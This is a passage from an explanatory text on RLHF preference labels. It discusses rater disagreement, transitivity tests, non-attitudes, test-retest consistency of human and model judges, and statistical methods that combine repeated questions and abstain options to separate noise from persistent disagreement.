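Win rates can pass the triangle test even when the raters are thoroughly inconsistent. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, constructed a case with 100 rounds of answers. In 66 rounds the person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and in the other 34 all three preferences are reversed. Every round is circular, but the win rates are almost identical to the first adviser's and pass the test. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of which answers came from the same round.

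Even if every rater is consistent, many different pools can produce the same win rates. Suppose the raters split 50–50 on each pair of the three poems. Half might rank them abc and half cba, which makes b everyone's second choice and a natural compromise. Or half might rank them bca and half acb, which makes c the compromise and puts b first for half the raters and last for the other half. Both pools give the same win rates, so the developer can't distinguish them by collecting more pairwise labels.

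One objection is that a pool can match almost any win rates, so saying that labels come from a pool explains very little. That's true for a single comparison, because some split of the population matches any percentage. With more responses, the pool still has far more freedom than one Bradley–Terry rater. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and a Bradley–Terry rater's nine gaps between scores determine all 45 win rates. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) includes a proof that the win rates available to pools fill a region with as many dimensions as there are pairs, so no equation like the odds rule relates one win rate to the others.

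The region still excludes many sets of win rates. If the three win rates among three responses were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 100%, they would break the triangle limits a third of the time. Seven responses can be arranged in seven triples so that every pair appears in exactly one triple. Each triple then has an independent two-thirds chance of passing, so at most 6% of random sets of win rates for seven responses are compatible with any pool. The triangle limits are sufficient only for up to five responses. Larger sets must meet further conditions, and *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) concludes that a manageable complete list appears out of reach because a closely related problem is NP-hard.

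We can test whether win rates are consistent with a pool of raters, but passing the test is weak evidence for the pool, because a single rater whose preferences change with mood would pass just as easily. Better evidence that different people want different things has to come from looking beyond win rates at what raters disagree about.

### What raters disagree about

If raters disagreed only out of carelessness, their disagreement should have little to do with the content of the responses. *Diverging Preferences* examined this in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets with several raters on each pair. It counted a pair as diverging when raters chose different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

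In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who considered it significantly better. These cases are hard to explain as close calls, since a rater who can barely tell two responses apart should report a slight preference. They could still result from one rater missing a serious mistake.

The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and listed the likely causes, often more than one for each pair. These are the most common.

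| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One chatbot response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and people who want advice can reasonably differ about which is better. Another prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." In one response, the chatbot described itself as a robust database, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A minority of cases involved errors in the responses, the cause of disagreement most consistent with raters making mistakes.

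This is good evidence that disagreement has a pattern, but weaker evidence about why any particular rater voted as they did, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text and didn't interview the raters. If one response has 356 words and the other has 53, a disagreement will look like a dispute about length even if a rater chose at random. The samples were also small: the researchers built their list from 100 pairs per dataset and checked it on 50 more, where three of them agreed only moderately about the causes (a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

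Ordinary reward models capture little of the disagreement between raters. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores from 1 to 5, predicted nearly as large a gap between two responses when raters diverged (1.22 points on average) as when they agreed (1.57 points). Developers who want a model to reflect the disagreement can use methods such as distributional preference learning or pairwise-calibrated ensembles.

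In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness by relabelling 150 pairs from six datasets. Three people estimated how many out of ten raters would prefer each response, and the researchers compared the average with the predictions of a popular open reward model. On prompts with one correct answer, such as the capital of France, the correlation was 0.80 and the typical error was 16 percentage points. On prompts with several good answers, such as the best season of the year, the correlation fell to 0.57 and the error rose to 26 points. However, the estimates are guesses about a population, and all three people may have erred in the same way.

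Relabelling since these two 2024 studies has complicated the idea that some pairs are simply divisive. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students relabel 720 items from Anthropic's dataset. Each item went to two students, who judged it at two different times, once by scoring each response separately from 1 to 5 and once by comparing the two responses and saying how much better the winner was.

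Overall agreement was similar in both formats, but the students disagreed about different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' answers differed by at least three points. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and unrelated sets of that size would score about 0.1. If stable differences in taste were the main cause of disagreement, the same two people should have disagreed about mostly the same items in both formats. Some mismatch is inevitable with only two raters per item, but the result suggests that z should include the form of the question as well as the person.

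The students weren't much more consistent with themselves than with each other. Dsouza and Kovatchev converted each student's separate scores into a preference for one response, the other, or neither. These preferences matched the same student's direct comparisons 60% of the time, while direct comparisons by two different students matched 59% of the time. The difference is larger after correcting for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.50 for the same student across formats and 0.40 for two students.

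## The case that some labels express no stable preference

The students who relabelled Anthropic's dataset contradicted their own judgments nearly as often as they contradicted each other's, perhaps because they had no settled view of some items. On those items, a rater would have preferred neither response until they had to choose, so the label would be neither a noisy measurement of what the rater wants nor a vote. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this happens often, especially when raters judge questions of value. They think researchers who debate how to combine the answers of people who disagree must first ask whether each answer expresses a preference at all.

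### Answers without opinions

The argument draws on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers correlated only weakly on several issues. Many apparently had no attitude to report. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results change substantially when "I don't know" is an option.

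The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. They may choose A over B and then give B the higher score. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. People who construct a preference do care about something, but their answer depends on what comes to mind when they are asked.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four categories. Their examples are two or three scores out of 100 that one person gave to the same chatbot response.

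| Category | What produces the answer | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The form requires one | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Whichever consideration is on the rater's mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
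| Measurement artifact | A failure of the process, such as not reading the response | A reply that only repeated the user's prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater's own values or tastes, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

They don't think every label is suspect. When one response is clearly better, raters probably do have a stable preference.

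### Conflicting scores

Their evidence comes from PRISM, whose raters score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, whose raters score how harmful a prompt is. To find similar prompts, they used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a 15-point gap as inconsistent, which is about one standard deviation of the usual change.

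By this measure, 20% of the PRISM pairs (136 of 683) and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs (240 of 673) were inconsistent. The typical rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of their own similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

These figures overstate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 conflicting PRISM pairs involved the same response. In the other 71, the rater scored different responses and may have had good reason to score them differently. The 56% figure also seems to come from a much larger set of pairs, since an appendix has 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, and 55% of them conflict.

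The PluriHarms figures rest on seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered only three of those pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, they judged one prompt to be more harmful. For example, they thought it worse to ask what personal details a school keeps about its pupils than to ask how it records grades. In about 106 of the 240 conflicts, the rater had given the higher score to the prompt that the researchers also thought was worse, which looks more like good judgment than instability.

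The equivalent prompts are better evidence. On those three pairs, 17% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

The strictest test used 44 PRISM cases in which a person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt twice. The two scores were 15 to 90 points apart, with an average difference of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. They had picked the cases because the scores conflicted, so these shares don't measure how common non-attitudes are in a whole dataset. The classification also depends on the researchers' interpretation.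 They called a conflict a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind it, which helps explain why all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and the like ended up in that category.

A rater can give conflicting scores but consistent pairwise labels. Suppose a rater gives the two goldfish poems 80 and 60 on Monday, then 60 and 40 on Thursday after becoming stricter. Both scores fall by 20 points, but the rater prefers poem A on both days. Another rater gives them 51 and 50, then 50 and 51. Those scores easily pass the 15-point test, but the pairwise label flips. The PRISM and PluriHarms results are a good reason to repeat pairwise comparisons, but a developer can't use them to work out how many labels would change.

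### The same question two weeks later

Few researchers have asked human raters exactly the same question twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported raters' agreement with themselves, over half of them about machine translation. Most of the papers that reported the time between repeats had repeated the question in the same session, when raters might still remember their first answer.

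Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test, in which sixteen online workers labelled the same items twice, two weeks apart. The workers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a post was offensive or whether one sentence followed from another. They gave the same label both times in 74% of cases, while two different workers agreed 67% of the time.

Individual workers agreed with themselves between 67.5% and 81.5% of the time, so the inconsistency wasn't due to a few careless people. However, the researchers chose items that earlier raters had disagreed about, and ordinary items would probably give more consistent results. None of the tasks involved choosing between two chatbot responses.

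One study tested whether raters' agreement with each other and with their own earlier answers could explain why people disagree. The hypothesis was that an item is a matter of opinion if raters disagree with each other but stick to their own answers, and ambiguous or difficult if they also contradict themselves. Two experts labelled each item subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed, and their final labels had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement. A changed answer can therefore show that a label is unstable without showing whether the rater lacked a preference, found the item hard or wasn't paying attention.

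### Defending a choice you didn't make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifty people recruited online compare pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One person praised a rejected answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star for its "specific and accurate information", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

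People can evidently find reasons for either response, as we would expect if they construct preferences on the spot. But the 91% of swaps that went unnoticed are not wrong labels, because Wu made each swap after the person had chosen. The experiment measured whether people noticed the change, and someone who forgets a choice might still make it again. Some explanations matched the response the person had originally chosen, which suggests the person remembered something about it.

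### When raters share a mood

Raters' answers may also depend on their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. Their labels would then partly reflect the strain of the work.

If raters' moods vary independently and push their answers in different directions, the effects largely cancel out over many labels, but a shift in one direction doesn't. If 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, an even split becomes 53–47, however many labels the developer collects. The resulting gap in reward scores is only 0.12, but with β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the model writing the comforting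 response rather than the other one by 3.3.

Nobody has yet shown that this happens. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the numbers above are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' taste for unconditional support will grow as they are exposed to more distressing content. Testing this would require companies' private records of who labelled what and when. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot study that would compare the emotional style of three versions of an open model, Tulu 3, to check whether their measures of style work. The pilot couldn't show that raters' moods caused any difference.

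### Model judges that contradict themselves

It's much easier to repeat a question to an AI rater, because its first answer can't affect its second unless a developer includes it in the prompt. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three openly available models to judge the same chatbot conversations three times, with identical instructions and settings. The judges could pick either chatbot or declare a tie. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases. The three models scored between 0.27 and 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

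Part of the inconsistency arises because language models normally choose each word at random, favoring more likely words. Developers can prevent this by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely word. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) did this with a newer and larger set of judges. The 16 models tested for consistency had an average test–retest reliability of 0.94 on the same benchmark, MT-Bench, and 0.91 on a harder one.

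A judge with its randomness turned off will repeat even an arbitrary answer, so asking it the same question again doesn't show whether its preference is stable. A better test is to change something that shouldn't matter. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of the MT-Bench items and 17% of the harder ones.

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested judges on whether summaries were faithful to their sources. With random sampling turned off, the judges agreed with human labels about as often as they did in a normal run. Taking the majority verdict of three normal runs raised accuracy by one to three percentage points, which suggests that the judges tended to give the right answer and that some of their flips were ordinary noise.

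Models can also be talked out of their choices. Wu calmly told 15 model judges that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the false claim when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When only the choice remained, one of those nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%.

### Is a 75% preference good enough?

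One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that unstable answers are still useful. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and its strength is easy to measure. In the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to a difference of about 1.1 between the scores of A and B. A developer can train on this preference without knowing why the person sometimes chooses B.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often right for constructed preferences, where people weigh reasonable considerations differently on different occasions. They object that the same percentage can come from something the model shouldn't learn. A rater who always picks the poem on the left will choose A 75% of the time if A is on the left in 75% of the comparisons. This rater looks the same under a standard model of noisy choice as one who mildly prefers A.

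The harm these labels do depends on how raters choose when they have no preference. Suppose 40% of raters care about the difference between the goldfish poems and prefer A by 60–40, while the other 60% don't care. If the indifferent raters choose at random, A still gets 54% of the labels. If they all choose the longer poem, and that is B, A's share falls to 24% and the reward model learns to score B higher. Randomising the order of the poems makes a habit of choosing the left one harmless, but it doesn't correct for a habit of choosing the longer one.

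Even random labels may be more harmful than they look. Wu randomly swapped half the labels in the training data for reward models, which left no information about which response people preferred. The models' scores still rose with response length, with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on the original labels.

### Consistent about the wrong thing

Repeating questions can expose raters who answer at random, but not raters who consistently misunderstand the task. Suppose a user writes that their dog has died. One response explains how to arrange a cremation, and the other offers comfort. The developer wants raters to pick whichever would help this user more, but one rater takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and chooses the cremation advice each time.

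A rater who chooses the more informative response will choose it again next month, whichever side of the screen it's on and however the developer rewords the user's message. They'll apply the same rule to other prompts, so their answers will be consistent. Consistency checks only compare the rater's answers with each other, so they won't detect that the rater's preference, though genuine, isn't the one the developer meant to ask about.

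A developer can look for this kind of misunderstanding by asking raters how they interpret the instructions. They can also compare groups of raters who give similar answers overall and look for items on which the groups systematically differ. Clearer instructions might then remove a disagreement that looks like a conflict of values.

Some model judges have a similar problem. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, with a test–retest reliability of 0.99, but it also had the strongest position bias of the 21 models in the study. Checking only whether it repeated its answers would have missed this bias.

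### Who gets filtered out

Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the raters who produce unstable labels, the obvious remedy, changed which prompts in PluriHarms counted as harmful. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, compared with random selections of that rater's scores. They then simulated panels of five raters and took the majority view on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

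They also report that filtering shifts the mean rating by 13.2 points out of 100, but their appendix shows that this is the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. The more consistent raters judged prompts more harshly, so removing the others would still make a model trained on the labels more cautious.

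It isn't clear that the stricter raters are more reliable. The consistency measure contains no repeated questions, and a rater who carefully distinguishes mild privacy requests from serious ones will have widely varying scores within that theme. That rater could count as inconsistent without ever contradicting themselves. Age, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Filtering by consistency therefore wouldn't obviously exclude a particular demographic group, but it would exclude many of the people with more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether it would produce a better reward model.

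Filtering with true repeats can also change whose preferences win. Suppose 30% of raters always choose poem A, and the other 70% choose poem B four times out of five. B gets 56% of the labels. Raters in the second group will agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so a rule that keeps only raters with at least 75% self-agreement will eventually remove them all, leaving only labels for A. Keeping only the most consistent answers, as Repeat Ranking does, similarly favours strong preferences.

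With few repeats, the result of such a rule also depends partly on chance. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. A rater whose true self-agreement is 75% could easily score from 55% to 90% on 20 items. That range is wider than the gap between the most and least consistent workers in the two-week study.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by letting raters say they have no preference. This removes doubtful answers and keeps each rater's other answers. It may remove many answers, judging by the share of ties in MultiPref.

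## What asking the same question again reveals

If the same raters see the goldfish poems twice, a developer can count how often they contradict themselves. Comparing this with how often they contradict each other shows how much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between raters.

### From flips to a variance

Suppose rater i picks poem A with probability p_i. The average of p_i over the pool, which we can call p̄, is the win rate. Two raters drawn at random disagree if one picks A and the other picks B. This can happen in two ways, each with probability p̄(1 − p̄), so

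disagreement between raters = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

Only the win rate appears in this formula. Collecting single labels from more people gives a more precise estimate of the win rate, but no other information about this comparison.

Now put the comparison to one rater twice. If the first answer has no influence on the second, rater i gives two different answers with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). Averaging over the pool gives

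disagreement within raters = average of 2p_i(1 − p_i) = 2p̄ − 2 × (average of p_i²)

Subtracting this from the disagreement between raters cancels the 2p̄ terms and leaves

gap = 2 × (average of p_i² − p̄²)

The expression in brackets is the variance of p_i across raters, which is the persistent disagreement. The gap is twice that variance. The three pools below have the same 70% win rate.

| Pool | Disagreement between raters | Disagreement within raters | Gap | Variance of p_i |
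|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Half pick A 90% of the time, half 50% | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

In the mixed pool, half the raters strongly prefer A and the other half don't lean either way. When asked the same question again, the first half contradict themselves 18% of the time and the second half 50%, which averages to 34%. Two different raters disagree 42% of the time, so stable differences between raters account for only 8 percentage points, or 19% of the disagreement. A small gap between the two rates therefore doesn't mean that raters are alike.

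The variance also doesn't show who holds which preference. If 7.5% of raters always picked B and everyone else picked A 76% of the time, the win rate and both kinds of disagreement would match those of the mixed pool, even though the mixed pool has no minority that firmly wants B. Asking each rater a third time would begin to distinguish the two pools, since 43% of raters in the mixed pool would pick A all three times, compared with 40% in the pool with the firm minority.

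### What anonymous labels leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly which explanations are compatible with each kind of label. They count a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0. The average answer, μ, is 0.4 when the win rate is 70%. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the raters' average answers. Because A and B are now two units apart, τ is four times the variance in the table, which gives 0, 0.84 and 0.16 for the three pools. The share of answers for which the rater has no preference is α. When the form forces a choice, the researchers assume that a rater with no preference tosses a fair coin.

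Their theorem says that anonymous labels fix μ and leave τ and α free within these limits:

α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Every combination within the limits produces the same labels. For the goldfish poems, between 0% and 60% of the answers could come from raters with no preference. At 60%, their coin tosses give each poem 30% of the labels and the other 40% all go to A, so the 70–30 split could come from a pool in which nobody prefers B.

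To check this, Saravanan and colleagues simulated 143 different pools, each with a 70% win rate. They drew 100,000 anonymous labels from each pool, and the labels were essentially the same for every pool.

The theorem also limits every statistical test. Suppose one pool is unsure, another is firmly divided, and both produce the same anonymous labels. A test that returns "divided" 30% of the time for one pool must do so 30% of the time for the other. It is wrong about the unsure pool 30% of the time and about the divided pool 70% of the time. Whatever the percentage, the two error rates add to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

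This result applies to each comparison separately and does not require a rater's answers to different questions to be consistent with one another. Win rates for several responses can still rule out some pools of raters who each rank the responses consistently, as in the triangle test.

### Repeats and an abstain option

Asking the same rater twice makes τ identifiable. It equals the covariance of the rater's two answers, which is the average product of the answers minus μ². Once we know who the rater is, the two answers are independent, so any covariance must come from differences between raters. In a firmly divided pool the two answers always match, so their product is always 1 and τ is 1 − 0.16, or 0.84.

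Asking the same question again can't distinguish a rater with no preference from one whose preference changes from moment to moment, because both change their answer half the time. Saravanan and colleagues use three pools that each split 50–50 to show that an abstain option distinguishes the two.

| Pool | Same-rater repeats | Answers when raters can abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a passing preference, equally likely to favour A or B | Differ half the time | Half A, half B |
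| Nobody has a preference | Differ half the time | Everyone abstains |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | Never differ | Half A, half B |

Abstention alone doesn't distinguish passing preferences from firm ones, so a developer needs both abstentions and repeated questions. Repeats still narrow the possible values of α. If no rater ever changes their answer, none of them can be tossing a coin. If every rater picks A 70% of the time, up to 60% of the answers could be coin tosses, with each rater preferring A on the other 40% of occasions.

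The theorem assumes that raters abstain exactly when they have no preference. But some may abstain to save effort, and others may choose anyway because they think the developer wants an answer. A single abstain button also combines "these are equally good" with "I can't compare these". Separate buttons would show how common each is.

Repeating a question reveals more when raters can abstain, because the developer can see whether the same people abstain each time. Suppose 30% of answers are abstentions. If the same people always abstain, 30% of raters will abstain twice. If every rater abstains at random 30% of the time, only 9% will. The developer can also see whether people who often abstain lean towards A or B when they do choose.

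### How many repeats are enough

To estimate τ, Saravanan and colleagues multiply the two answers in each repeat pair, average the products and subtract the square of the average anonymous label. With n anonymous labels, this estimate is too low by (1 − μ²)/n on average, because random error in the average label makes its square too large. The shortfall would be 0.084 for ten labels on the goldfish poems, a tenth of the largest possible value of τ, and 0.002 for 512 labels. An exact correction replaces the square with (n × square − 1)/(n − 1). For seven votes to three, this changes the subtracted term from 0.16 to 0.067.

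The paper then examines how many labels a developer needs to choose the right response to disagreement. Under its rule, the developer queries if the abstention rate is above a threshold, which means collecting richer feedback or declining to use the comparison. Otherwise, the developer personalises the model if persistent disagreement is above a second threshold, and treats the variation as noise if it isn't.

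Suppose τ and α are each at least 0.1 away from their thresholds, and the developer accepts a 5% chance of making the wrong decision. For one question, the following numbers are sufficient:

repeat pairs: (32 / 0.1²) × ln(6 / 0.05) ≈ 15,300

anonymous labels: (128 / 0.1²) × ln(6 / 0.05) ≈ 61,300

labels with an abstain option: (2 / 0.1²) × ln(6 / 0.05) ≈ 960

There are four times as many anonymous labels as repeats because squaring the average can double its error, and the total is more than any developer would collect on one pair of poems.

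Saravanan and colleagues simulated 360 questions. The right decision was to denoise for a third of them, personalise for a third and query for a third, and all three groups had the same win rates. Each question had 512 anonymous labels, between 2 and 64 repeat pairs, and the same number of labels with an abstain option. Accuracy was at chance with anonymous labels alone. Repeats alone identified the questions to personalise but did not separate the other two groups, and the abstain option alone identified the questions to query. They report that only the combination reliably identified all three groups.

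These small budgets come with almost no guarantee for any one question. With 64 repeat pairs and 512 anonymous labels, the paper's 95% interval for τ extends about 0.63 either way, though τ can only range from 0 to 1. The error is smaller under an ordinary normal approximation. By that estimate, random error with 64 pairs would push roughly 15% of the "denoise" questions over the threshold for personalising, and fewer than 400 repeat pairs would give a margin of error of 0.1 if the win rate is already known precisely. The formal guarantee needs much more data because it covers the worst case and leaves slack at several steps.

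The simulated raters followed the same formulas as the proofs, so the test checks the mathematics but not whether human raters behave this way.

A developer studying a whole dataset needs far fewer labels per comparison, because the gap formula also holds on average across many comparisons. They could ask one rater twice and a different rater once about each of 5,000 comparisons. These 15,000 labels would measure the average gap to within about two percentage points. In the two-week study by Abercrombie and colleagues, for example, only about a fifth of the disagreement was persistent. Such an average doesn't show which comparisons are divisive.

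### When the second answer isn't a fresh one

The formula assumes that a rater's second answer is independent of the first, but raters can remember what they chose. Suppose every rater has a 70% chance of picking A at first, but half of them remember their first answer and repeat it. Disagreement within raters falls from 0.42 to 0.21. The formula then gives a variance between raters of 0.105, half as much as for a firmly divided pool, even though every rater has the same chance of picking A.

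Linking a rater's answers to different questions avoids this problem, and Shirali and colleagues propose a training method that uses pairs of linked answers. But these pairs can't show how often people contradict themselves. AI raters avoid the memory problem too, but if a developer turns off their randomness, they repeat the same answer, and the formula counts even an arbitrary verdict as a persistent preference.

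Waiting longer between repeats makes raters less likely to remember their earlier answers but gives them more time to change their minds. Suppose raters are firmly split 70–30, and in the weeks between showings a fifth of them replace their preference with one drawn at random from the same 70–30 mix. Raters now contradict themselves 8% of the time, and the measured variance falls from 0.21 to 0.168. Whether this is a problem depends on how the developer will use the result. A developer who wants to personalise a chatbot for next year should exclude preferences that last only a fortnight.

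Habits can also look like tastes. Suppose nobody cares about the poems, but half the raters always pick the left one and half always pick the right one. If each rater sees the same layout twice, nobody flips, and the results look exactly like a firm 50–50 split in taste. Choosing the layout at random for every showing fixes this. Raters then flip on the half of repeats that swap the poems, so they contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. Swapping the poems on every repeat would overcorrect, because these raters would flip every time and the measured variance would be negative.

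Even the win rate can mislead a developer who doesn't know how people choose when they have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues' bounds for this case allow A to have a 70% win rate when 30% of raters prefer B, nobody prefers A, and the other 70% have no preference and pick A out of habit.

Random layouts don't correct for a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That rater adds to persistent disagreement just as one who loves jokes does. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance measures how much of the disagreement is stable, but not whether it reflects people's values.

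### One person asked many times

The same reasoning applies to a single person over time, and psychologists have argued about it at length. Someone who picks A 14 times out of 20 may prefer A and have made six errors, or may have preferred B on those six occasions.

Regenwetter and colleagues favour the explanation that preferences change, as in their story of the adviser who always picks the nearest meeting place. They think it's reasonable to blame errors when a person is highly consistent, but people often choose each option about half the time, and a theory with error rates near 50% explains very little. They point to an earlier study that avoided circular preferences only by allowing error rates above 25%.

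In a 2011 reply, Birnbaum argued that errors are unavoidable. To answer correctly, a person has to read both options, remember them, weigh them up and press the right button. If people lift a 100-gram gold coin and a 105-gram one once each, about 20% will judge the lighter coin heavier, though nobody would rather have less gold. Some people choose an even chance of $84 or $10 over an even chance of $95 or $12. A researcher who didn't allow for errors would have to conclude that these people prefer less money.

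Both explanations fit a single percentage, but they can predict different patterns when the question is repeated a few minutes later. The statistical test that Regenwetter and colleagues used assumes that each answer comes from a freshly drawn preference, so one answer doesn't help predict the next. Birnbaum uses a true-and-error model, which assumes that a person's preference stays the same within a block of questions but may change between blocks, and that answers are subject to independent errors.

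### Separating errors from changes of mind

Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, describes the simplest experiment. Each block contains the same choice twice, separated by other questions. The buttons can be swapped for the second showing, so that a consistent person has to press the opposite one. Let p be the share of blocks in which the person truly prefers A, and e the chance of an error, which is below one half. Then

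P(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(B both times) = (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²

P(different answers) = 2e(1 − e)

The flip rate alone gives the error rate, and the researcher can then find p from the other two equations.

The variance formula also applies with blocks in place of raters. In each block, the person picks A with probability 1 − e if they prefer A at that time and e otherwise. The variance of that probability across blocks is p(1 − p)(1 − 2e)². If the preference never changes, p is 0 or 1 and the variance is zero.

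Birnbaum gives several invented sets of results to show what the experiment could find. These are three of them, each for 100 blocks.

| A both times | A, then B | B, then A | B both times | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 | 24 | 36 | A fresh preference at every showing, or a fixed preference for B with 40% errors |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 | A true preference for B in 63% of blocks, with 11% errors |
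| 20 | 25 | 5 | 50 | Neither model |

Suppose two people each choose between A and B twice in each of 100 blocks. One picks A both times in 16 blocks and B both times in 36, while the other does so in 30 and 50. Both pick B 60% of the time overall, so only the repeats distinguish them. Independent answers would produce about 36 blocks with B both times, so a count of 50 shows that the person's preference usually lasted from one showing to the next. When the count is 36, the repeats can't distinguish frequent errors from constantly changing preferences, because both give the same results.

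The person with 25 switches to B and only five to A doesn't fit the true-and-error model, which makes both kinds of switch equally likely. *Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013), a defence of the other approach, had criticised true-and-error models. According to Birnbaum, it claimed that a model that lets preferences change between blocks would be impossible to test. Birnbaum's example is a counterexample to that claim.

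A record of each block also reveals circular preferences that pass the triangle test. In another of Birnbaum's invented examples, from 2011, one person makes all three choices among a, b and c in each of 200 blocks. The person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a in 71 blocks, whereas independent answers would produce about 55 such blocks. In the best true-and-error fit, the person has a circular preference in 66% of blocks and a consistent ranking in the rest, with errors on about 20% of answers. No mixture of consistent rankings with errors fits nearly as well.

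Circular preferences seem to be rare. In one experiment with gambles, Birnbaum and a colleague estimated that about 1% of people truly had them. *Risky decision making* (2016) lists three attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment, by researchers on both sides of the debate, and none reproduced the circular pattern he reported.

### What people did when asked twice

Birnbaum also reanalysed the repeated choices in that experiment. The 327 participants chose twice between each pair of five gambles. For one pair, 181 people took the safer gamble both times, 75 took the riskier one both times, and 71 switched. If the two answers had been independent, only about 143 people would have chosen the safer gamble twice. The independence model fitted badly for all ten pairs, while the true-and-error model fitted all ten with the same number of parameters.

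Averaged over the ten pairs, these counts imply that two different people would disagree 38% of the time, while the same person asked twice disagreed 16% of the time. By the gap formula, stable differences between people account for a little over half the disagreement. Memory may have made people look more consistent than they were, and choosing between gambles isn't much like judging poems. Still, this is good evidence that asking twice can reveal substantial differences between people.

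Participants also varied in how carefully they answered. Just over half, 183 people, changed their answer on at most one of the ten pairs, and their estimated error rates were 4% or less. For the other 144, the rates ranged from 9% to 32%. On one pair, an estimated 81% of the more consistent group truly preferred the safer gamble, compared with 50% of the rest. Dropping inconsistent people would therefore have changed the result, as it did for harmful prompts in PluriHarms.

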